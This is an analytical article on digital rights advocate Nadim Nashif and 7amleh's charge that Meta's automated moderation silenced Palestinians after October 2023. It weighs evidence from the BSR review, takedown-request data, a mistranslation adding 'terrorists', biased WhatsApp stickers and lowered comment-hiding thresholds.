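# Nadim Nashif on automated moderation bias against Palestinians after October 2023

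## Nashif, 7amleh and how Meta moderates content

Nadim Nashif is a digital rights advocate who co-founded 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, and runs the Palestinian organisation from Haifa, in northern Israel. The name, pronounced "hamleh", is Arabic for "campaign". Nashif argues that during the war in Gaza, automated systems at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, silenced Palestinians while leaving incitement against them online. The war followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which an estimated 1,200 people died in Israel. By mid-December more than 18,000 Palestinians had died, largely in Israeli bombardment, as Human Rights Watch recorded in a report that month on Meta's treatment of Palestinian content.

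The dispute between 7amleh and Meta is older than the war, though, and so are the rules and software that it concerns.

Nashif had long experience of community work before he took up the subject. He founded Baladna, an association for Arab youth, and the youth wing of the political party Balad, according to his biography at Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network. 7amleh does research, monitoring, training and advocacy. Its main tool in its dispute with Meta is 7or, the Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations, a website where users report removals and restrictions and can attach screenshots. 7amleh uses the reports as research data, and its staff also ask the companies to reverse decisions they think are wrong. For example, 7amleh (2026) says that it contacted TikTok directly when the company removed the account of the Gaza journalist Bisan Odeh in January 2026, and that TikTok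 restored the account the same day.

7amleh belongs to Meta's Trusted Partner programme, through which selected civil society groups flag urgent cases to Meta and explain local context. But Internews, an organisation that supports independent media, reported in 2023 that partners often waited weeks or months for an answer, even where harm was imminent. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), 7amleh's own study of Meta, includes that criticism. "Platformicide" is 7amleh's term for what it regards as the structural and intentional erasure of Palestinians from social media.

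7amleh criticises Meta but also plays a small part in Meta's process for correcting mistakes. This makes its records valuable, since they include Meta's answers as well as users' complaints. However, 7amleh campaigns about the errors it counts, and it counts only the cases that aggrieved users chose to send in.

### The path of a post

Moderation at Meta starts with written rules, the Community Standards. Users post too much for people to check, so software checks posts first. Meta builds classifiers, programs that score how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. In the process that Meta (2022) describes, a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer.

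The link between score and action is the confidence threshold, the score at which the system acts without waiting for a person. An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 comments break a rule. With a high threshold, the system might remove 500 of those and 100 innocent comments. With a lower one it might remove 900 violations and 3,000 innocent comments. Most of the removals are now false positives, meaning permitted content that the system treats as a violation, and yet the classifier is exactly the same as before. Innocent comments so outnumber the rest that even a small error rate among them swamps the correct removals. Meta acknowledges the trade-off: technology that is too aggressive, it wrote, "will remove millions of non-violating posts". (Meta lowered some of its thresholds in October 2023.)

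The example assumes the same error rate for everyone. If a classifier is less accurate in one dialect, people who write in it will have more innocent posts removed at the same threshold, even if nobody intended it.

In *How technology detects violations*, updated in October 2023, Meta says that for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90 per cent of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. This figure does not measure accuracy, so it does not show how often any of the above happens.

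Posts that the software cannot settle go to human review. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, other software ranks these posts, putting possible offline harm and fast-spreading violations first, and sends each one to reviewers with suitable language and subject knowledge. The reviewers' decisions then become training data, so a reviewer who misreads a dialect passes the mistake on to the classifier. A user's complaint may not reach a human reviewer, because Meta lets its technology handle reports about content it can analyse.

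A violation can also add a strike to the account, and strikes add up to restrictions. In February 2023 Meta raised the threshold for read-only limits on Facebook from the second strike to the seventh. If a user appeals and wins, Meta removes both the strike and the penalty. But Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that reviewed Meta's moderation in 2022, pointed out that a mistaken strike stays on the account if the user never appeals. In more than 300 of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected in late 2023, users gave evidence that the appeal option was unavailable or produced no result.

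Meta is now changing parts of this process. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), it described experiments with more advanced AI in enforcement, but said people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

"Censorship", the word that Meta's critics mostly use, covers several different actions:

- Removal deletes a single post, story or comment.
- Hiding takes a comment out of other readers' view without deleting it.
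- Suspension closes a whole account, for a time or for good, along with everything in it.
- Feature limits leave the account open but stop its owner from, say, liking, commenting or broadcasting live.
- Reduced distribution leaves everything in place and shows it to fewer people.

Shadowbanning, the usual name for reducing the visibility of a user's account or posts without telling them, is by far the hardest of these to establish. BSR found in 2022 that Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds. A user who suspects shadowbanning has little evidence except a fall in views, which can have other causes. In May 2021, two Instagram faults cut the reach of stories worldwide, and Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever its politics.

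### The rule on dangerous organisations

The dispute centres on Meta's Dangerous Organisations and Individuals (DOI) policy, which bars groups and people Meta designates as violent from having accounts and restricts what everyone else may post about them. Under the current text, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, Meta removes glorification (justifying or celebrating a group's violence), support (giving money or aid, recruiting, passing on official communications) and representation (claiming to be a member or running a page in the group's name). For the strictest tier, which includes the organisations on the United States government's terrorist lists, Meta also removes "unclear references".

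Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine are both on the American list. Both are political movements with armed wings, and Hamas was also the governing authority in Gaza. Unlike most people, Palestinians thus have ordinary reasons to mention a designated group. BSR noted in 2022 that the policy had no exception for praising such a group in its governing capacity, so a compliment to a public service could in principle count as a violation. DOI violations also carry particularly steep penalties, so each mistake does more harm.

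Meta allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but users have to make their intent clear. Where it is ambiguous, Meta says, "we default to removing content". Its examples of forbidden support include a direct quotation from a designated group with no caption that condemns it, discusses it neutrally or reports it as news. A journalist who hurriedly uploads a Hamas statement without a caption therefore breaks the rule, though one line of context would have made the post acceptable. Software has to distinguish between these two kinds of post quickly and in Arabic.

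In one well-known case, in May 2021, Facebook removed a post that an Egyptian user had shared from Al Jazeera Arabic's page. The Oversight Board, an external body that Meta created to review its decisions, concluded that the post did not violate the rules. Mona Shtaya, then 7amleh's advocacy manager, recounted this in CJR's *When content moderation is selective* (2023).

The same policy also affects mourning posts, because of the word "shaheed". Usually translated as "martyr", it is a common term for the dead, including civilians. The Oversight Board found that for years Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to a designated person, without applying the exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion. Families were allowed to use it for relatives who were not designated, but a system that treats the word as a warning sign can still remove their posts, and Cristiano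 describes such cases in 7amleh's records. Meta ended its blanket treatment of the word as praise in July 2024.

### May 2021 and the BSR review

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, in East Jerusalem, grew into wider violence, including Hamas rocket fire on Israel and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. 7amleh set up a form for people who thought a platform had wrongly restricted their posts. It received about 500 submissions in roughly two weeks, according to CJR's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023). Shtaya wrote that 85 per cent of them concerned Meta's platforms and that 7amleh got many of the posts restored.

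The restorations are the strongest part of this evidence because Meta itself reversed each decision. The total is weaker evidence because it comes only from people who chose to fill in the form. It cannot show what proportion of Palestinian posts Meta wrongly removed, or whether Meta treated Israelis better or worse.

The Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta commissioned BSR to carry it out. Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, examined individual cases and studied internal data on enforcement in the two languages. It published its review in September 2022.

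BSR's central finding was that the way Meta moderated content during the crisis had apparently harmed the rights of Palestinian users, including their freedom of expression and their right not to suffer discrimination. After adjusting for the number of speakers of each language, BSR found that Meta over-moderated Arabic content more than Hebrew content, meaning that it acted more often against content that the rules allow (BSR calls this "over-enforcement"). Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating Arabic content at significantly higher rates than Hebrew content. Meta under-moderated Hebrew content more than Arabic content, meaning that it failed more often to act on content that the rules forbid.

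BSR proposed mostly mundane causes. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days cases rose as much as tenfold. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, a less common dialect, and they had been trained on the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand it. Reviewers of Hebrew content, by contrast, nearly always knew both the language and the context.

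In the best-known error, an employee of one of Meta's outsourcing contractors, rather than a classifier, added #AlAqsa to a block list. The employee was updating the list from US Treasury Department terms, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade. The hashtag disappeared from search results during a crisis, just after Israeli police had entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR attributed the error to a lack of oversight.

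Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and restricted their accounts, and it failed to remove some incitement against Israelis and some praise of Hamas.

BSR distinguished intentional bias, which means deliberately treating some people differently, from unintentional bias, in which policies that look neutral or exist for legal reasons affect some people differently from others. It did not identify intentional bias at Meta, either in the company as a whole or in individual employees, but it did identify "various instances" of unintentional bias. For example, American terrorist designations fall disproportionately on organisations that identify as Muslim, so a policy based on those lists will affect Palestinians more often, whoever applies it.

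Meta's critics have tended to overstate the review's findings. Shtaya wrote that it "proved" Meta's policies to be biased against Palestinians. That is a fair account of the policies' unequal effects, but it overstates the review's certainty, because BSR hedged nearly every causal claim and had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. BSR also judged Meta's figures too weak for formal publication, so outsiders cannot check the size of the gap. A joint statement by rights groups, published by Human Rights Watch (2022), welcomed the review and in the same paragraph described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate", although BSR's text does not support "deliberate".

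BSR's review does not rule out intentional bias, either. BSR was working for Meta, largely from information that Meta supplied, and it warned readers not to treat the result as an audit. Its description of the bias as "unintentional" also applies to 2021. If Meta left a disparity in place after reading about it in a review it had commissioned, that would start to look like a choice, so it matters how quickly Meta made repairs.

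### What Meta had changed by September 2023

Meta (2023) reported in September 2023 that, by 30 June, it had completed five of BSR's 21 recommendations, was working on ten and had closed the other six. Four of the closed items were measures that Meta said it already had in place when it first responded to the review.

Meta had made some concrete changes. It had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. Contractors could no longer add words to block lists without approval from an internal team, and Meta knew of no repeat of the #AlAqsa error. It had also reviewed the ban on "praise" in the DOI policy. The Intercept (2023) reported in August that a rewrite allowing "social and political discourse" was circulating inside the company. Experts told the outlet that the replacement term, "glorification", would probably be just as ambiguous. The public wording did not change until December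 2023, two months into the war.

Meta also marked as "complete" the recommendation to assess a classifier for particular Arabic dialects, but it had promised only software to recognise which dialect a post is in. Such software helps send a post to the right reviewer but does not by itself improve the judgement of the post. 7amleh (2023), replying on 27 September, welcomed "the addition of a dialect-specific Arabic classifier", which was more than Meta had announced. It also welcomed the Hebrew classifier and the DOI changes, asked for data on how accurately the classifier detected hate speech, and objected that Meta was closing items too early. 7amleh also asked for figures on takedown requests from governments, especially from Israel's Cyber Unit, which asks platforms to remove content. Meta had promised to publish such figures and was still working on them in 2025.

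The war began ten days after that reply. Meta soon admitted internally that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, according to the Middle East Institute. "They're doing something," Nashif told CJR that November when asked about Meta's improvements. "But it's not very effective." Meta's system for sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect went live in November 2024, thirteen months into the war, according to its final update on the review (Meta, 2025). The system addressed what BSR considered one of the most likely causes of wrongful removals.

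## Nashif's charge of a double standard and Meta's reply

Within days of the Hamas-led attack, Nashif was complaining that Meta removes too much Palestinian speech and too little incitement against Palestinians. On 11 October 2023, in Raseef22's *Meta faces bias allegations in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2023), he said that social media platforms showed "a clear and unmistakable bias in favor of Israel". By then, 7amleh had recorded 99 cases of removed content or restricted accounts, and 160 of hate speech and incitement, mostly in Hebrew. He attributed the bias partly to Meta's classifiers, saying that the Arabic one had been running since 2015 while the Hebrew one was only a few months old.

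The rest of Nashif's charge was political. That November he told CJR that there was "a lot of politics" in what Meta enforced and how, and that its claim to enforce the same rules for everybody was "not real". Wrongful restrictions, in his view, serve "the powerful side". He also said that social media is supposed to be the voice of oppressed people, especially when mainstream media neglect their side of the story. Here he was asking for more than equal treatment. Critics can hold Meta to its promise to apply the same rules to everybody, but that promise does not commit it to favouring the weaker party in a war.

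Meta apologised that autumn for several faults that hit Palestinian content, including one that removed images of hospital-bombing victims as nudity. In a briefing of 1 November 2023, 7amleh treated these "glitches" as a continuation of systemic bias, because they kept affecting the same users. The pattern gives that view some support, since random faults would not keep affecting one group, but a classifier that is weak in Palestinian Arabic would produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. 7amleh itself suggested neglect more than malice, questioning the company's "seriousness" about building models that can handle Arabic and Palestinian contexts.

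Nashif's language hardened over the next three years. In mid-October 2023 he accused Meta of a "double standard" for treating two similar hashtags differently. By August 2024 he was criticising the rules themselves. Commenting on a policy about phrases such as "boycott Arab stores", he said that Meta's framing "inherently shows a bias towards Israel", in a Guardian article reproduced in News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*. In 2026 he also criticised Meta's monetisation programmes. 7amleh had reported that settler-affiliated pages earned revenue through them, while Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza could not join because of where they lived. Nashif called this a "vicious cycle" that rewards violent posts, in Middle East Eye's *Meta 'financially enabling' Israeli settler violence against Palestinians, report says*.

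That August, Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, quoted Nashif on "deeper structural bias and racism" in Meta's moderation systems. He was commenting on 7amleh's study of 3,520 reported cases, in which Cristiano defines "platformicide" as both intentional and structural erasure. In that statement, Nashif called the bias structural but did not call it intentional. The phrase "deliberate erasure" in Salama's *Meta censoring Palestinian content* is a podcast presenter's wording, used to introduce an interview with Nashif. The distinction matters because comparing similar posts can establish a double standard, but proving intentional erasure requires evidence of what people at Meta meant to do.

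### Comparing Arabic with Hebrew

On the first day of the war, Meta hid search results for the Arabic hashtag "Al-Aqsa Flood" but left the Hebrew hashtag "Swords of Iron" searchable. In *Meta faces users allegations of censorship Pro-Palestinian voices on Instagram*, Ali Ahmad and Faour (2023) quoted Nashif's explanation that the Hebrew hashtag was "mainly used by state actors who get treated preferentially". According to 7amleh, Meta's reason was that the Hebrew hashtag did not violate its policies.

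Al-Aqsa Flood is Hamas's name for its attack, and Swords of Iron is the Israeli army's name for the war that followed. The two are comparable in that sense, but not under Meta's rules, because Meta designates Hamas as a dangerous organisation and does not designate the Israeli army. Meta may therefore have applied its rule consistently and still produced a lopsided result. Nashif described the Arabic hashtag as "all-encompassing", and people who used it only to follow the war also lost access to it. The example supports his claim of unequal effects, but it is weak evidence that Meta favours officials.

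"Erase Gaza" is a better test, because the phrase calls for destruction whoever uses it. 7amleh found the Hebrew hashtag active on Instagram in the first weeks of the war. Meta later banned it, according to Abukhater's report for 7amleh, *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza* (2025). Yet in August 2024 the slogan spread again through Instagram's story templates, which let users copy a design with one click. Users shared these templates tens of thousands of times, and some came from the accounts of serving soldiers.

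Ihab Al-Jariri, editor of the radio station 24FM, told Al Jazeera that the station published the same news reports in Arabic, English and Hebrew, and that Meta restricted only the Arabic versions. The comparison is useful because only the language differed, but it rests on one editor's account, and nobody has repeated it across many outlets.

Meta also misses some hateful content in Arabic. The GWU Program on Extremism's *Rise of Online Antisemitism in Arabic Six Months Post October 7* found that platforms lacked robust tools for detecting antisemitism in Arabic. *Arabic and English Antisemitism on Social Media Platforms Post-October 7*, from the Israeli institute INSS, also described major gaps in enforcement. These findings are compatible with over-moderation of Palestinians, because a system that quickly removes posts mentioning Hamas can still be slow to recognise coded hatred of Jews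 in the same language.

### 7amleh's counts of hostile Hebrew posts

7amleh's most quoted evidence of under-moderation comes from its Violence Indicator, a language model that labels Hebrew posts as hateful or violent towards Palestinians. It had labelled 699,958 posts by early November 2023, according to Global Voices, and 7amleh (2023) announced on 14 November that the total had passed one million. Dawn reported that it was over 15 million by December 2024.

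Most of these posts were on X, not on Meta's platforms. *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025), another 7amleh publication, counted 12,482,041 posts in 2024, 79 per cent of them on X and 21 per cent on Facebook. The index did not cover Instagram. Quoting the whole total against Meta overstates the Facebook figure almost fivefold.

How 7amleh gathers posts also affects the result. It searches X for hateful and violent keywords, and on Facebook it picks hundreds of pages and collects their posts and comments. In the first twelve days of the war, the model labelled 103,000 of the 120,000 collected posts as hateful or inciting, according to Maktoob Media's *Palestinian digital rights group says 103,000 instances of hate speech in Hebrew*. 7amleh was looking where it expected to find hatred. This is a sensible way to find examples, but the resulting 86 per cent does not estimate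 the share of all Hebrew posts that were hateful.

Salahat and Qadi estimate the system's accuracy at 84 per cent. That figure does not show how many of the errors were innocent posts it flagged and how many were hateful posts it missed, so nobody can use it to correct the total. Trends are also uncertain because access to X's data changed in January 2024 and 7amleh's own collection changed that September.

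The labels are also much broader than "incitement", the word that news reports often use. Of more than 2.5 million Facebook posts that the model flagged in 2024, Abukhater classes about 208,000 as hate speech, over 410,000 as smear campaigns and 17,403, less than one per cent, as incitement. Global Voices' *Digital erasure* (2025) reports that Sada Social, another organisation that monitors Palestinian digital rights, recorded about 87,000 instances of incitement across platforms in 2024, 41 per cent of them on Telegram and 35 per cent on X. There was plainly a great deal of hostile Hebrew content, but estimates of the amount depend heavily on who is counting and how. None of these totals measures how much of it Meta removed.

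### Verified cases, test adverts and looser rules

A smaller set of figures in Abukhater's report is more useful for judging Meta. Between October 2023 and May 2025, 7amleh's staff manually checked 2,265 cases of harmful content on Meta's platforms and reported them to the company, which removed most of the content. Those removals suggest that Meta's own systems had missed real violations.

Abukhater also lists posts that stayed online. In May 2025 the Israeli finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, wrote that two named West Bank towns should look like flattened districts of Gaza. His post is much closer to a call for violence than one by the ambassador Danny Danon, who used "human animals" while discussing a video of soldiers being kidnapped. 7amleh reported another post that read "Nakba 1948 - 2025", invoking the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948 as something to repeat, but Meta found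 no violation.

7amleh also tested Meta's pre-publication review of adverts. In November 2023 it submitted 19 adverts in Hebrew and Arabic with slogans such as "burn Gaza", and Meta approved them. On 26 May 2025 it submitted 40 in Hebrew, half aimed at users in Israel and half at users in the West Bank. Meta approved all 40, including one that called for burning Gaza "with all its inhabitants". 7amleh never intended to run the adverts. The tests are good evidence that Meta's advert review still missed blatant incitement against Palestinians 18 months after the first warning, but they are not evidence of a double standard, because Abukhater describes no matching adverts against Israelis.

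In January 2025, between the two tests, Meta relaxed its policy on hateful conduct, announced that notes written by users would replace fact-checkers, and narrowed its automatic filters to "high-severity" violations. These still included terrorism, so Meta's software would keep searching for praise of Hamas but leave less severe hate speech until somebody reported it. Amnesty International warned that the changes could fuel mass violence, according to Days of Palestine's *Amnesty* (2025). Salahat and Qadi expected more violent Hebrew content but acknowledged that the full impact was unclear, and it remains so. The approval of all 40 adverts doesn't show what effect the changes had, because Meta had approved such adverts before them. Meta has also abandoned a proposal from the BSR review to track how much hateful content targets particular groups. In its final update on that review, Meta cited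 limited resources and said that changes across its policies took precedence.

### Meta's defence

Meta rejects Nashif's charge. In October 2023 it said its rules were the same in every country and that there was "no truth to the suggestion" that it was silencing people on purpose, as quoted in Fox Business' *Meta unleashes plan to control 'potentially unwelcome or unwanted' comments*.

Meta's best argument is the situation it faced. In the three days after the attack, it removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic, and its removal rate rose sevenfold, according to JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023). It set up an operations centre that included fluent speakers of both languages, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Facebook to remove posts, comments supporting Hamas*. It also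 warned that the volume of reports might lead it to remove permitted posts in error. The European Union was pressing platforms to act under a new law that allows fines of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta removes 795,000 posts after EU rebuke on Hamas content*. A company in that position would probably accept more wrongful removals even if it had no view about Palestinians.

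In a letter to United Nations experts, Meta (2024) said that non-discrimination and freedom of expression had guided its crisis measures. By June 2025 it counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including the four already in place in 2022. It says that no other company has commissioned and disclosed an outside human rights review of its conduct in Israel and Palestine.

This is a good answer to the charge of malice but a weaker one to the charge of inequality. The figure of 795,000 combines Arabic and Hebrew posts, so it does not show whose innocent posts Meta removed. Paul (2024), in *Israel/OPT*, reported for The Guardian that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation of Arabic but not of Hebrew. Without comparable measurements, Meta could not know whether it was enforcing its rules equally.

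### Government requests and the question of intent

Nashif and Meta disagree most sharply about why the errors happen, and much of that argument concerns Israel's requests to remove content. The Cyber Unit, part of the state attorney's office, sends these requests. They are often voluntary, meaning no court has ordered the removal and Meta can refuse, but it rarely does. The office reported that Google and Facebook honoured about 90 per cent of more than 14,000 requests in 2018. A representative of the unit gave the same rate for 2,150 requests to Facebook early in the war, according to 7amleh's *Digital Suppression During War* (2023). The unit also claimed credit for the action against the Arabic hashtag.

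In April 2025, Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* reported that Meta had complied with 94 per cent of Israeli takedown requests since 7 October 2023, removing more than 90,000 posts in an average of 30 seconds. Every request contained the same complaint text, regardless of what was in the posts. Only 1.3 per cent of the requests concerned users in Israel, while more than half concerned users in Egypt, Jordan and Palestine. Whistleblowers said that Meta skipped human review for these requests and then used the results to train its AI.

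Drop Site News also estimated that wider automated enforcement had affected a further 38.8 million posts, and described the whole crackdown as "directly orchestrated" by Israel. The leak supports that description much better for the 90,000 removals than for the 38.8 million posts. Meta had its own reasons to expand automated enforcement, and the article does not show that Israeli requests caused the expansion. 7amleh nevertheless cited both figures as evidence of Israel's coordination with Meta.

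Meta (2025) replied that it does not remove content "simply because someone tells us to". It first checks a post against its own policies, and if the post breaks none of them, it carries out a legal review and human rights due diligence. Meta also said it was transparent about government requests, but it meant requests based on local law. It has promised figures on removals under its own rules, which would cover the disputed cases, but has not yet published them.

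In June 2026 The Intercept published more internal records in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*. Israel had asked Meta to remove posts that supported Iran, mourned its supreme leader or showed missile impacts, and some requests did not claim that the posts were illegal. Meta complied with some of the requests, but the records do not make clear why. The requests repeated wording about the Hamas attack from requests made during the Gaza war. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said this suggested that Israeli officials "don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully". But a source told The Intercept that Israel had also lobbied for a blanket rule against images of war damage on its territory, and that Meta had so far declined.

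A high compliance rate is ambiguous. In *A Perspective on Meta's Moderation of Palestinian Voices*, Hendrix (2024) asked Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, whether Meta might remove most of what Israel reports because most of it breaks the rules. Fatafta answered that the rules are questionable and that users have a right to know when a government prompted a removal. She also pointed out that Israel has staff and access that Palestinians lack.

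Her last point shows how unequal effects can arise without discrimination by Meta's reviewers. Even if every post Israel reports breaks a rule, Meta would still remove more Arabic violations than Hebrew ones if nobody with the same resources and access were reporting the Hebrew posts. Reviewers could also approve careless requests from any government, out of haste or deference, with no particular attitude to Palestinians. Compliance data record how Meta responded to requests, while unequal effects, which BSR found in 2021, appear in the error rates for different groups. Neither kind of figure alone can establish deliberate discrimination, because that depends on motive.

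A source in the Meta department that enforces its content rules told Drop Site News that internal reviews had found frequent removals of permitted pro-Palestinian content. The source said that when staff raised this, leaders replied that they preferred over-enforcement to leaving violations online. If this is accurate, Meta's leaders knew about the wrongful removals and accepted them, though the reason they gave was fear of missing violations rather than hostility to Palestinians.

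Drop Site News also saw messages in which Jordana Cutler, Meta's policy director for Israel and the Jewish diaspora and a former adviser to Benjamin Netanyahu, told employees to look for content about Ghassan Kanafani. Kanafani was a Palestinian novelist and a spokesman for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine who died in a car bombing in 1972, decades before the United States designated the group a terrorist organization. The messages are the most specific evidence that an individual at Meta sought removals of Palestinian content. However, the DOI policy gave Cutler a basis for the request, and Meta strongly disputes accusations that its staff are biased. More than 200 employees signed a letter accusing the company of "censoring, rebuffing, and penalizing" colleagues who raised concerns about its moderation of Palestinian content. The letter is evidence of how Meta treated dissent,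 but only indirect evidence of why it removed posts.

Fatafta rejects BSR's finding that the bias was unintentional, arguing that Meta had heard about the discrimination for years and chose not to address it. This is the strongest argument for intent, and Meta's final update gives it some support. The company declined to give users more specific reasons for strikes, citing "other higher priority workstreams", and had earlier cited limited resources for not tracking hate by target group. But Meta did build a Hebrew classifier and a system for sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, though it did so late. That record fits a company that knew about the problem and put other work first, but it is not enough to show that Meta wanted to erase Palestinians from its platforms.

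## Three disputed systems: translation, stickers and lowered thresholds

In the first weeks of the war, 7amleh's complaints about Meta's software included a translation tool that called Palestinians terrorists, a sticker generator that drew them with guns, and comment filters that were stricter for Palestinians than for anyone else in the region. 7amleh presents all three as signs of bias against Palestinians. Managers at Meta chose the filter settings, but there is no evidence that anyone there chose what the translation and sticker tools produced.

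### A translation that added "terrorists"

In October 2023 a TikTok user called ytkingkhan, who is not Palestinian, tested a fault in Instagram's translation that a friend had pointed out. His Instagram bio contained the English word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah" ("praise be to God"). The technology news site 404 Media reported that when he pressed "See translation", Instagram displayed "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". Instagram translated the Arabic phrase alone correctly, as "Thank God". After he published a video about the fault, the full combination produced a shorter translation that still contained "Palestinian terrorists".

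The test shows that the Arabic phrase alone did not cause the error. But he removed the word and the flag together, so the test does not show which mattered. A fuller test would also have tried other nationalities in the same position.

Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but did not publicly explain the cause. Six days later, some people suspected a disgruntled employee or state interference, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Internally, Meta had declared a "site event", an urgent problem that needs immediate repair. It investigated and blamed hallucinations by a machine-learning system, meaning output with no basis in the text the system was given. The Verge's *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023) quoted a document on this that The Wall Street Journal had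 seen.

That finding counts against the theories of sabotage, but it doesn't explain why the system added "terrorists". Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave 404 Media a possible explanation. Modern translation systems process many words together and learn which ones tend to appear near each other in their training text, much of which is English from the internet. If that text often links Palestinians with terrorism, the system may add the link to a translation even when the user wrote nothing about terrorism. Bhatia also mentioned the shortage of data on smaller Arabic dialects, but this explains less here because the phrase is common across the Arabic-speaking world and Instagram could translate it.

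Nicholas and Bhatia stressed that they could not be certain, since Meta had not said which model Instagram used. Nicholas added that any bias might lie in the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else, and that the best remedy would depend on where it lay. 7amleh was much more certain, attributing both the translation and the stickers to "bias in training datasets" and calling the result "AI-driven dehumanization". It may well be right about the cause, but it offered no evidence from inside the systems. Scripps News reported in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation adds 'terrorist' to profiles* that Nashif had told The Guardian 7amleh was tracking the translation error, but the remarks it quoted from him were about shadowbanning.

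Meta does not dispute that the error put a slur into people's own profiles. The error is much weaker evidence about moderation, because the tool did not remove content or restrict anyone. The error would affect moderation only if a reviewer or another program relied on the English version.

### Guns in WhatsApp stickers

In early November, The Guardian tested a WhatsApp feature that generates stickers from typed prompts. According to a press report reposted by the British website SACPA, "Muslim boy Palestine" produced four pictures of children, one holding an AK-47-style rifle, and "Palestine" produced a hand holding a gun. One user's screenshots showed a man with a gun for "Palestinian". Arab News' *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (2023) reports that "Israeli boy" produced children playing football and reading, and "Israel" produced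 a dancer and a man with a flag. Even "Israel army" produced unarmed soldiers smiling and praying.

Accounts differ on how consistent the results were. Mezha.Media (2023) wrote that they varied between users, though all three Palestinian prompts produced images with weapons in some form. According to the report on SACPA's site, several users got the same results. These accounts may both be roughly true, because image generators have a random element and can repeat a theme without repeating a picture. These few images do not show how often the tool depicted Palestinians with weapons.

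Because the sticker tool was also given Israeli prompts, its results are still better evidence of unequal treatment than the translation error, which had no such comparison. The tool left guns out of a picture of an army, where they would have been accurate, but drew a child with one. One guess is that Meta blocked weapons in military prompts without thinking to do the same for prompts that name a nationality.

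Meta employees had reported the problem and escalated it internally. Kevin McAlister, a Meta spokesperson, said the company was addressing it and that the models could return "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs as with all generative AI systems". This is true, but it does not explain why the reported mistakes were all biased against Palestinians, since a tool that was merely unreliable would err both for and against them.

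Generating a stereotype is a different fault from moderating speech badly. A classifier that wrongly hides a comment deprives a user of something they wrote, whereas a sticker of an armed child is an insulting picture made by Meta's own product. Checking the classifier for bias means comparing its error rates between groups, while checking the sticker tool means comparing what it draws for similar prompts. Meta could retrain the sticker tool without changing how it moderates posts.

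The stickers are therefore a reason to check Meta's classifiers, but not proof that they are biased. A classifier that had learned the same association might treat the word "Palestinian" or the flag as a warning sign. According to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Instagram reportedly hid comments containing the flag emoji that October after labelling it "potentially offensive". It is unclear whether the software had learned to do this or someone had programmed it to.

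### Three changes to the thresholds

The comment filters are the best documented case of Meta treating Palestinians differently. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* that hateful comments surged on Instagram after 7 October. Managers made the automatic filters stricter across the region, then stricter again in the Palestinian territories only.

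Warren's letter quotes the Journal's figures. Meta normally hid a comment when its system rated it at least 80 per cent likely to break the rules. It cut that threshold to 40 per cent across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25 per cent for users in the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the 40 per cent setting had worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from there broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. Muslim employees objected, and one wrote, "What we’re saying and what we’re doing seem completely opposed at the moment."

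7amleh has described this change inaccurately. It said that Meta's systems needed only 25 per cent confidence before "taking down" Arabic or Palestinian content, and two of its staff repeated the claim in January 2026 in The Polis Project's *Algorithmic Politics*. The Journal's figures were for hiding comments rather than deleting posts, and the lowest depended on users' location, not their language.

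Meta also lowered its thresholds for automatic removal, which may have added to the confusion. It told the Oversight Board that it had done so for graphic content, according to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, and for hate speech, incitement and harassment, according to the Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. The changes covered content from both Israel and Gaza, in every language.

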